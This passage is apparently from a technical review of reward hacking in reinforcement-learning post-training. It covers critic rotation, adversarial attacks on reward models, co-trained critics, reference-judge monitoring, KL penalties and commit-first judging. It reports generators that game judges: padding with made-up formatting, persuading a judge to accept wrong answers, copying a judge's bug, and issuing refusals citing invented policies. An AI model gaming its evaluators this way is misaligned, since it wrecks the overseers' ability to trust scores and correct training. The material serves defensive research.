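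Dropping a criterion has little effect if another criterion in the rubric is nearly the same. If three criteria repeat one requirement and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and keeps or drops each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears 50% of the time. Block dropout did better than independent dropout in both subjects and at all three generator sizes. Similarly, replacing a whole judge with a near-copy hardly changes which flaws go unpenalized.

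Dropout doesn't correct the judge's mistakes on the criteria that remain. Late in the ordinary science run, 37% of all criteria passed under the training judge but not under the reference judge. Dropping half the criteria during training lowered this share only to about 30%.

### Switching critics in phases

Long phases differ from rotation because the order of the critics matters. After hundreds of steps with critic A, a generator may have learned a trick that A rewards. Training against critic B can undo this if B gives higher scores to answers without the trick, but if the trick doesn't affect B's scores, nothing pushes the generator to drop it.

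Suppose the generator uses the trick with probability $p$, and critic B scores answers without it higher by $\Delta$. In the simplest case, where a single parameter controls $p$, the gradient that discourages the trick has size

$$p(1-p)\,\Delta$$

This is largest when half the answers use the trick and shrinks towards zero as the share approaches 0% or 100%. If 99.9% of answers use it, about 98% of groups of 16 contain no answer without it, so critic B has no better answer to reinforce. If only 1% use it, about 85% of groups contain no example to penalise. GRPO's scaling strengthens the signal from mixed groups, but groups in which all or none of the answers use the trick still provide no signal about it.

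Critic B therefore tends to make the trick rare without eliminating it, and the trick can return when critic A does. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* calculates a pattern's exposure by multiplying the number of answers per step by how often the generator produces the pattern and how often the critic wrongly accepts it. In its experiments, no pattern with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps. Suppose critic A accepts the trick 90% of the time and each step has 256 answers. If the untrained generator used the trick once in 10,000 answers, its exposure was 0.02. If the trick still appears in 1% of answers when critic A returns, its exposure is 2.3, so the generator could learn it more easily the second time.

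Very short phases avoid this problem because the generator has little time to specialise, but they behave much like random rotation. *RHyVE* (2026) compares abrupt and smoothed switches between reward functions written by language models. It treats the choice as a trade-off between stability and keeping what the generator has learned, and doesn't claim that any of the methods guarantees safe switching. Its reward functions are not learned judges of text or audio.

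In a more relevant experiment, reported in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a generator with 410 million parameters in four rounds. In each round, they collected preferences between the latest generator's answers, trained a new reward model as the critic and optimised a generator against it. A larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, supplied the preferences in place of people and also served as the reference evaluator.

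When each round continued from the previous generator, a new critic often did not repair the damage. The generator overoptimised again in the second round, and its average reference score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in its outputs, which fits the formula above. Restarting each round from the original generator worked much better. Starting each round partway between the old and new generators gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover.

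### Retraining on the generator's latest outputs

Training moves the generator towards outputs that a frozen critic never learned to score. Retraining the critic in rounds addresses this. Wolf and colleagues got encouraging results when each round restarted from the original generator. In the first round, the reference score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at divergences that high.

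The best results came from training each new reward model on the preferences from all rounds so far. This gave the fourth reward model four times as much data as the first, and larger datasets themselves reduce overoptimisation. But training on only the latest preferences, with no increase in the amount of data, also did much better than a single round, so fresh outputs seem to help too. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

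If labels are expensive, it matters which outputs the developer labels. An ordinary sample may contain no example of the critic's worst error, as in the three-output example from the theory section. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proposes envelope sampling, which uses a few expert labels to correct a judge before training. It picks outputs to limit how much quality the trained generator could lose, assuming that true quality lies within a certain distance of the judge's scores. In experiments on clinical notes and a controlled test of flattery, corrections based on these outputs reduced reward hacking, while corrections based on ordinary outputs did not.

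#### Searching for flaws before the generator finds them

A developer can also train a second generator to attack the critic. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, call their method Adv-RM. The attacker learns to write answers that the target reward model $R_1$ scores highly and another reward model $R_2$ scores poorly, by maximising

$$R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y)$$

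with $\lambda$ set between 8 and 12. It earns this reward only if $R_1$ scores the answer above the average ordinary answer to the same prompt.

The researchers kept the answers on which the two models disagreed unusually strongly. They paired about 1,000 of these with ordinary answers, marked the ordinary ones as preferred, and added the pairs to the original preference data. They then trained a new reward model from scratch on the combined data. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked.

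The attacks exposed flaws in leading reward models. A Skywork model with 27 billion parameters gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt. One Nemotron model tolerated gibberish in the middle of a long text, and another rewarded answers without punctuation. In a human evaluation of 50 examples per method, the attacks succeeded 79% to 100% of the time, depending on the model.

When Bukharin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter generator against the repaired critic, it stayed better than the starting model for two to three times as many steps as in ordinary training, but its best quality was only slightly higher. Adv-RM therefore mainly delays the decline in quality, and it takes about three times as much computation. Adding many more than 1,000 attack examples made the results worse, possibly because the examples were too similar.

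Adv-RM needs no new human labels because it assumes that an answer is bad if one reward model scores it much lower than the other does. That assumption usually held for the extreme answers the attacker found, but the attacker can't find errors that both models make.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) further supports training critics on attacks. Compared with generators trained against the ordinary critic, those trained against such critics drifted less, and a language-model judge preferred their answers. The critic with the strongest adversarial training was less accurate than the ordinary one on standard test data but still led to better generators, so a developer who chose between the two by their test results would have picked the worse one for training.

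Rubrics can go through a similar process before training starts. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, had one model write answers that met every criterion but contained a serious defect. In one example, an answer correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia, and the rubric checked only the name. Another model then revised the rubric to catch the defect, and the cycle repeated for up to seven rounds. Training with the revised rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 settings across three generators. The rubrics were not revised during training, even if the generator found tricks that the first model had missed.

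### Critics that learn alongside the generator

Updating the critic throughout training lets it respond when the generator finds new ways to raise the score without improving quality, but it also changes the generator's target. A changing score can make it unclear which outputs deserved their reward, and can destabilise training. For this reason, *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of language models for chemistry, kept its critic frozen.

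A changing critic also needs a source of correct information. Rentschler and Roberts used the generator's current weights as its own judge, so the judge changed at every update, but accuracy still collapsed.

In *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the critic was a small model that compared each solution with the known answer. At every training step, a program that checks mathematical answers picked out one of the generator's correct solutions for each problem, and a language model rewrote that solution to reach a wrong answer. The critic then learned to score the correct version higher. In a preliminary test, 96% of the solutions the program accepted were correct, but it rejected 37% of all correct solutions because it couldn't read some answer formats. The program is therefore a good source of correct examples but too strict as a critic.

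| Training of the Llama generator (1 billion parameters) | Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 38.5% |
| Against the frozen critic | 24.8% |
| Against the program alone | 42.2% |
| Against the updated critic (Cooper) | 42.7% |

Updating the critic prevented a collapse, but using only a program that checks the answers gave almost the same improvement. The experiment is good evidence that updates can protect a learned critic, but weak evidence that a learned critic is worth having when such a program is available.

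The critic's accuracy on a fixed test stayed at around 89.7% throughout these updates. The frozen critic had scored 89.4% on the same test, so nobody could have predicted from these scores that only one of the two would fail in training.

#### A critic that chooses what to check

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to write a new criterion for each output. The critic names one thing that is probably wrong, such as a doubtful fact in a biography or an input that would break a program, and an outside validator checks it. The critic earns a reward if the error is real, and the generator earns one if it isn't.

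For eight-sentence biographies, this raised the share of correct facts from 65% to 89%. Checking every fact brought the share to 87% but needed almost six times as many checks.

The researchers also compared a critic that kept learning with a frozen one. In programming, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39%. The resulting generators solved 92.1% and 93.3% of the problems on HumanEval, a programming benchmark. They differed by only two problems out of 164, so the detection rates are the stronger evidence.

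A smaller generator trained with the frozen critic got a slightly higher share of its biographical facts right than one trained with the learning critic (82.5% compared with 81.7%), but it had learned to state fewer facts. It gave 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the generator trained with the learning critic gave 21.6. The method also depends on a validator that is usually right. Replacing the validator's verdicts with random ones left the share of correct facts below its starting level.

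#### A discriminator for live music

Music has no such validator, but it has many human examples. In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to play chords under a live melody without access to the upcoming notes. Fixed critics scored how well the chords suited the melody, and the generator learned to score well by repeating a few simple chords.

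The researchers added a discriminator that learned to distinguish the generator's chord sequences from those in human-written songs. If $D(y)$ is its estimate of the probability that sequence $y$ is human, the added reward is $-\log(1-D(y))$. For an ideal discriminator that sees equal numbers of both kinds, this equals

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{p_{\text{generator}}(y)}\right)$$

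The formula shows why an updated discriminator can protect variety even though it scores one sequence at a time. If a sequence makes up 1% of both the human and the generated music, its reward is 0.69. If its share of the generated music rises to 10%, the reward falls to 0.10 once the discriminator has adjusted. A frozen critic would keep giving it 0.69.

A discriminator that learns too quickly gives every generated sequence a low score, which leaves the generator with little to learn from. To avoid this, the researchers updated the discriminator once for every five generator updates during the first 200 steps. After that, they updated it only when its recent rewards to the generator averaged more than 1.0. The discriminator received 67 updates in 1,000 steps.

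| System | Melody notes that fit the chord | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 37% | 29.5 |
| Fixed critics only | 48% | 20.8 |
| Fixed critics and discriminator | 50% | 26.6 |
| Human-written chords | 73% | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without worsening the chords' fit with the melody. Doubling its weight lowered the fit to 46%, probably because the generator was then trained more to sound typical and less to match the melody.

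Twelve experienced musicians also played with three systems without knowing which was which. They gave the system with the discriminator the highest average ratings for how well it matched their melody, how quickly it adapted and how much control they felt. Its lead over an earlier system trained by reinforcement learning was statistically significant for adaptation speed and control. But the earlier system was also trained on less varied data and without a term that encourages varied output. The musicians never played with the same system without its discriminator, so the evidence that the discriminator itself helped comes mainly from the automatic measurements.

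### An audit of a repaired speech critic

Adv-RM ended its repairs when its own attack stopped working. In an October 2026 audit, Alavi and Williamson tested whether a speech predictor repaired against one attack also resists others. They repaired SSL-MOS, one of the four predictors in their benchmark, in three rounds. In each round, they repeated their codec attack with a new attacker and collected the alterations that succeeded. They then trained the predictor to rate the unaltered version at least half a point higher than the altered one, while continuing to train it on listeners' ratings.

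They compared this with a much simpler repair that used random alterations of the same size and no trained attacker. A third version learned from three kinds of attack at once.

| Predictor | Attacks that succeed, same codec | Another codec | Direct changes to the waveform | Agreement with listeners, familiar data | Agreement, 12 other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 7% | 100% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
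| Repaired on its own failures | 14% | 13% | 100% | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Repaired on random alterations | 2% | 20% | 100% | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| Repaired on three kinds of attack | 8% | 2% | 84% | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The repair did not reliably protect the predictor, even against the kind of attack used in the repair. The attack's success rate fell to 2% after the second round but rose to 14% after the third, and in two of the three repeats the repaired predictor ended up slightly easier to attack than the original. Random alterations worked at least as well, although they had a slight advantage because they supplied more training examples.

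Resistance did not transfer to another codec, where both single-codec repairs left the predictor more vulnerable than before. Training on three kinds of attack helped with that codec, but the resulting predictor agreed least with listeners outside its training domain, and agreement fell most on noisy speech. Alavi and Williamson suggest that a predictor taught to mark down altered audio also starts to mark down recordings that are merely noisy. Agreement hardly changed on the familiar data, so a developer who tested the predictor only on that data would have missed the drop.

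The repaired predictor seemed safer as a training target. When Alavi and Williamson trained their speech enhancement system against the original predictor, PESQ fell by 0.23. Against the repaired predictor, it fell by only 0.03, and against the one repaired on random alterations, it rose by 0.02. However, the changes in PESQ varied considerably across the three runs for each predictor, and the match to the clean waveform worsened by about 6 dB in every case. Without a listening test, it is unclear whether any system sounded better than another.

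The repaired predictor was also better at detecting damage from training against the original predictor than damage from training against itself. It gave the system trained against the original predictor 2.77, down from 3.72 before that training. But it gave 3.99 to the system trained against the repaired predictor, even though the match to the clean waveform had deteriorated almost as much.

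## Checks kept outside training and critics that answer first

Any evaluator's scores become less reliable as evidence of quality once a developer uses them to choose outputs or generators. Alavi and Williamson found this weakness in their repaired speech predictor.

### How a reference evaluator becomes a target

A developer can optimise for a reference evaluator without training on it, by keeping the checkpoint (saved copy of the generator) with the highest reference score. This is best-of-n selection applied to checkpoints. Suppose a developer compares 30 equally good checkpoints, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The winner's score will overstate its quality by about two points on average. Scoring the winner again on new prompts removes this overstatement.

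New prompts don't remove the evaluator's bias. If the reference judge overrates long answers, it will favour checkpoints that write them, and it will overrate those checkpoints on new prompts too. One choice among 30 similar checkpoints does little harm. But a developer may use the same judge to compare prompts, KL weights and training critics, then carry the winners into the next project. Each choice moves the system slightly towards whatever the judge overrates. A trustworthy final result therefore needs another evaluator that wasn't used in any of those choices.

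### Monitoring with two curves

The experiments with stronger judges suggest a protocol that developers can use in ordinary training.

1. Set aside prompts that the generator will not train on, and choose a reference judge from a different model family than the training judge.
2. At fixed intervals, have both judges grade the same answers to those prompts. Yang and colleagues did this every 20 steps, and Mahmoud and colleagues every 25.
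3. Save a checkpoint each time and plot both average scores.
4. Stop and read the outputs if the reference score falls over several checks while the training score rises.

The size of the gap between the training score and the reference score is a poor warning sign because one judge may be stricter than the other. If the reference score stays flat while the training score rises, that suggests further training is pointless, though a falling reference score is a stronger warning.

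With more prompts, the developer can detect smaller declines. If scores on individual prompts have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average score has a standard error of 2.5 points with 100 prompts and 0.8 points with 1,000. With 100 prompts, the developer would easily detect the fall of more than 20 points in Yang and colleagues' science run, but could miss the 3-point fall in their medical run. Using the same prompts at every check helps, because much of the variation between prompts then cancels out.

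A panel of reference judges costs more than a single judge and may not be more accurate. When Mahmoud and colleagues' panel rejected something unanimously, it agreed with human experts only about as well as its individual members did. A panel still makes the result less dependent on one company's model.

Some monitoring is possible without a reference judge. Wang and colleagues planted known flaws in judges and built a system that uses the prompts, rubrics, outputs and training scores to estimate when hacking began. In six runs, it located the onset more accurately than general-purpose coding agents, which often recognised hacking but dated it too early or too late. Planted flaws such as a bonus for blessings leave obvious traces, so the test is weaker evidence of how well the system would detect subtle factual errors.

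### A signal from the generator's own probabilities

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a monitor that uses only the generator. Their *self-internalisation gap* measures how far the generator's ordinary behaviour is from its behaviour when it can read the rubric, which it never sees during training. At each check, they put the rubric in the generator's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then compute the average log probability per token that the generator assigns to each answer, once with the rubric in view and once without it:

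$$\Delta = \text{mean}\big[\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(y) - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}(y)\big]$$

The result is normally negative, because the generator wrote these answers with the rubric's help. A value of −0.3 means a typical token is about 74% as likely without the rubric. As the generator learns to follow the rubric without seeing it, the value rises towards zero. Its absolute value is roughly the KL divergence per token between the generator's behaviour with the rubric and without it.

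In each of the four main runs, the measure's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the measure peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score. With the weak medical judge, it peaked at the same checkpoint as the panel's score for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter generators, and 75 steps earlier for the 32-billion-parameter one. Stopping at the measure's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training judge's highest score.

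The peaks are better evidence than the correlations. Both curves rise for much of each run, so they would correlate strongly even if the measure missed the later decline. The differences were also small in these medical runs, and each configuration had only one run.

The gap could also close if the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues ruled this out for the runs with the weak judge by having the panel grade those answers. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, well above those of the generator's ordinary answers at any point in training.

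More seriously, the measure counts following the rubric as success, so it can't detect flaws the rubric doesn't cover. If the rubric omits conciseness, for example, the measure can't flag long-winded answers. The measure kept improving until late in the medical run with the strong judge, yet judges who graded without the rubric preferred the untrained generator's answers.

### Early stopping and KL penalties in practice

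Early stopping preserves the best checkpoint but can't improve on it. It would have kept nearly all the benefit in Rentschler and Roberts's mathematics runs, where accuracy passed 90% before collapsing, but it wouldn't have helped in Zhou's, where accuracy never rose. The training score can't be used to tell when to stop. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs, that score peaked at the final checkpoint or within 25 steps of it.

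A KL penalty often fails to prevent hacking. Liu and colleagues trained a generator against their largest non-reasoning judge with penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The reference judge's scores showed similar hacking at every weight. Mahmoud and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 throughout, and their generators still exploited the weak judge.

The clearest success comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which tested small generators on GSM8K mathematics problems. A judge that saw the correct answer marked each solution from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the generators learned to earn high marks by adding excess brackets and made-up formatting tags.

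| Generator and source of reward | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, model judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B, model judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.5B, answer-checking program | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B, answer-checking program | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty prevented a collapse in the larger generator's accuracy but reduced what the smaller one learned from the program. Gradient regularisation did better in every row. It subtracts a multiple of the squared size of the training gradient from the objective, which steers the generator away from narrow peaks in the score. The reasoning is that quality rarely changes sharply between similar outputs, so a narrow peak is probably an error in the critic. But gradient regularisation could steer the generator towards an error if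 the critic is wrong over a broad range of outputs.

When the judge only accepts or rejects answers, the formula for the best generator under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so the ratio of right to wrong answers among them can't change. With the acceptance rates from the theory section's example, if the generator gets a question right 20% of the time, 44% of its accepted answers are correct. The ideal penalised generator therefore can't exceed 44% accuracy on that question, however weak the penalty.

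That limit helps if training would otherwise shift towards the wrong answers, but hurts if it would shift towards the right ones. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) gives an example of the harm. In one controlled setting, training had been making wrong answers rarer among those accepted. Raising the KL weight to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

### Critics that answer first

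Judges often accept a wrong answer to a question they could have answered correctly themselves. Zhou's remedy is *commit-first judging*, in which the judge writes down its own answer before comparing it with the generator's and accepts only if the two match.

The test used wrong answers from the self-play generator that had learned to persuade its judge. The judge still accepted 71.9% of them when told to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain. It accepted only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first, even though it could see the generator's answer throughout. A stricter version hid the generator's answer until the judge had solved the problem. On the full test set, this version accepted about 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones.

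If the judge really works independently, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore has a limit:

$$\text{FPR} \le 1 - s$$

where $s$ is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the generator got wrong. The judge solved 93% of the problems, so Zhou puts the limit at 7%. The actual rate was lower because two wrong answers to the same problem often differ. Questions that the generator gets wrong are often harder than average, however, so a judge's overall accuracy can make the limit look too low.

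Zhou attributes the improvement to the judge committing to its own answer first, but the judge may also have had more tokens for reasoning. In later runs with a Gemma generator, the ordinary judge could write up to 256 tokens, while the judge that solved the problem first could reason for up to 2,048. Those runs don't separate the effect of answering first from that of longer reasoning.

The method also worked as a training reward. Over three self-play runs, the judge that solved problems without seeing the generator's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The generator's accuracy stayed roughly flat, though, so the method prevented a misleading score but did not improve the generator.

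For programming problems, the result depended on the judge's ability. Zhou had judges choose the best of 16 programs and measured how far the judges' pass rate exceeded the true success rate. Committing to its own solution first reduced the excess from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

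#### When the judge's answer is wrong

In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) examined this weakness with a much stronger judge. Gozel declares a commercial interest as founder of a company that assesses automated evaluators, but has published the test programs and run records needed to check the results.

An audit of eight popular evaluation frameworks found 24 default judge configurations that could use the method, but none did. Nine included an instruction, much like the one that failed in Zhou's test, to reason step by step with the candidate answer already in view. Gozel traced all nine to one prompt through a copied typo.

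In the experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs for four small tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged them. Each run had 12 rounds of eight programs, and the two best programs from each round were the starting point for the next. Half of the score came from the judge and half from visible tests. Gozel counted a program as gamed if it scored at least 0.8 but failed a hidden set of tests. Two tasks were too easy to show any gaming.

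| Task | Judging method | Gamed programs in two runs (of 96 each) | Share of hidden tests passed at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging intervals | Ordinary | 90 and 93 | 0.667 in both |
| Merging intervals | Commit-first | 0 and 0 | 1.0 in both |
| Reading durations | Ordinary | 37 and 41 | 1.0 in both |
| Reading durations | Commit-first | 50 and 75 | 0.958 in one, 0.667 in the other |

On the interval task, the ordinary judge found the faulty line, described its effect correctly and cited it as a reason for full marks. Having the judge write its own program before grading eliminated the problem. On the duration task, the judge's own program wrongly accepted malformed input and passed only 0.667 of the hidden tests. In one run, the generator's final programs passed the same fraction of the hidden tests, while their training score was 0.99. The generator had probably learned to reproduce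 the judge's mistake.

Gozel recommends having the judge solve a few tasks with known answers before using the method. In three attempts at each task, Opus never solved the duration task and solved the interval task once. This fits the method's failure on the duration task, but one correct answer in three is a poor predictor of its complete success on the interval task. Opus happened to commit to a correct interval program in the recorded attempt, and another attempt might have set a wrong one as the standard. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved the interval task all three times, so a more capable judge isn't always better at a particular task.

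The hidden tests needed checking too. Gozel ran them on 16 deliberately faulty programs, and they caught 15. Two of the tests required behaviour that was not in the instructions, but removing them did not change any count of gamed programs. Developers could check a reference judge similarly, using answers with planted faults.

#### Tasks with many good answers

Commit-first judging requires an answer that can be matched, such as a number or a date. If the judge and the generator write different essays, the difference doesn't show which is better. Accepting essays that resemble the judge's would reward imitation, and asking whether the generator's essay is equally good brings back the original problem, that the score can rise without the quality. The same applies to two performances of a sentence or two piano pieces.

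Parts of an open-ended task may have a single answer. For example, a speech recogniser can transcribe the words in a synthetic recording without seeing the script. Zhou suggests that judges could commit to a rubric or a set of tests before seeing an open-ended output, but leaves this to future work. Committing first would stop the output from influencing the criteria, though a judge could still misapply them.

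### Rubrics based on verified outcomes

A program can verify the outcomes of some tasks, even though a judge must usually assess them from a written record. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) studied language models that handle customer requests and shop online. A model may report that it has booked a flight when the booking failed. The final state of the database shows whether the booking succeeded, but checking it can be slow or unsafe in a live system.

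The researchers collected records with known outcomes and had a language model repeatedly revise a rubric so that a judge's verdicts would match those outcomes. They then froze the rubric and tested it on new tasks. On customer service tasks, the judge passed 11.5% of failed attempts, versus 17.3% with a generic rubric.

False passes fell by a third, not by roughly half as the paper says. The rates are consistent with a fall from nine to six among 52 failures, and those three records account for the whole difference in overall agreement, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.248). On the shopping tasks, the new rubric ranked attempts slightly better, but its scores were slightly less accurate in absolute terms.

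The idea is sensible because the labels come from events that a fluent report can't change. But Quinn and colleagues did not train a generator against the rubric. A frozen rubric would be a fixed target like any other, so developers would need to keep collecting verified outcomes from the latest generator.

### Small, regular human samples

Human judgement is the most direct check on essays, speech and music, and a small sample is enough to find large problems. If a trick appears in 5% of outputs, a person who reads 60 random outputs has a 95% chance of seeing it. The invented-policy refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment appeared in all 100 outputs they read, so reading any one of those outputs would have been enough to find them.

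A person can also notice a gradual decline by comparing outputs with those of an earlier checkpoint. They should see the two outputs in random order, without labels or scores. When Mahmoud and colleagues' panel graded without a rubric, it preferred the untrained medical generator on 78% of questions. If people shared that preference, 25 comparisons would give a statistically significant result about 85% of the time. If the preference were only 55%, 25 comparisons would usually be too few to detect it.

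Reviewers need time and the right expertise, because a persuasive medical error may look correct to a layperson. Zhou notes earlier work which found that training on human feedback can teach language models to mislead human evaluators. Human ratings therefore also lose value as an independent check if developers train on them or repeatedly use them for selection.

### What the checks cost

The studies report costs in different units, and some of the figures cover only part of the work.

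| Method | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Reference judge at intervals (Yang and colleagues) | $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, compared with $0.15 and $0.60 for the training judge |
| Self-internalisation gap (Mahmoud and colleagues) | 3,000 sampled answers per check, with no judge |
| Gradient regularisation (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*) | 0.15 seconds per update instead of 0.06, when generating the answers took 7.4 seconds |
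| Solving the problem first (Zhou) | Up to 2,048 tokens per solution, compared with 256 per ordinary verdict |
| Testing whether a judge can solve four tasks (Gozel) | About 3p for the smaller judge and 15p for the larger one |

Periodically checking answers with the reference judge is much cheaper than training against it. Suppose training produces 256 answers per step, and the reference judge costs 20 times as much per answer as the training judge. Grading 300 answers with the reference judge every 20 steps would slightly more than double the cost of judging, whereas replacing the training judge with it would multiply the cost by 20.

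Solving the problem first can also take less compute than it seems to. If the judge works without seeing the generator's answer, it needs to solve each question only once, and a program can compare the result with every answer in the group. With 16 answers per question, a 2,048-token solution averages 128 tokens per answer, half the limit for an ordinary verdict. This saving isn't available when each output needs its own assessment, as with essays, and Liu and colleagues needed as many GPUs to run their reasoning judges as to train the generator.
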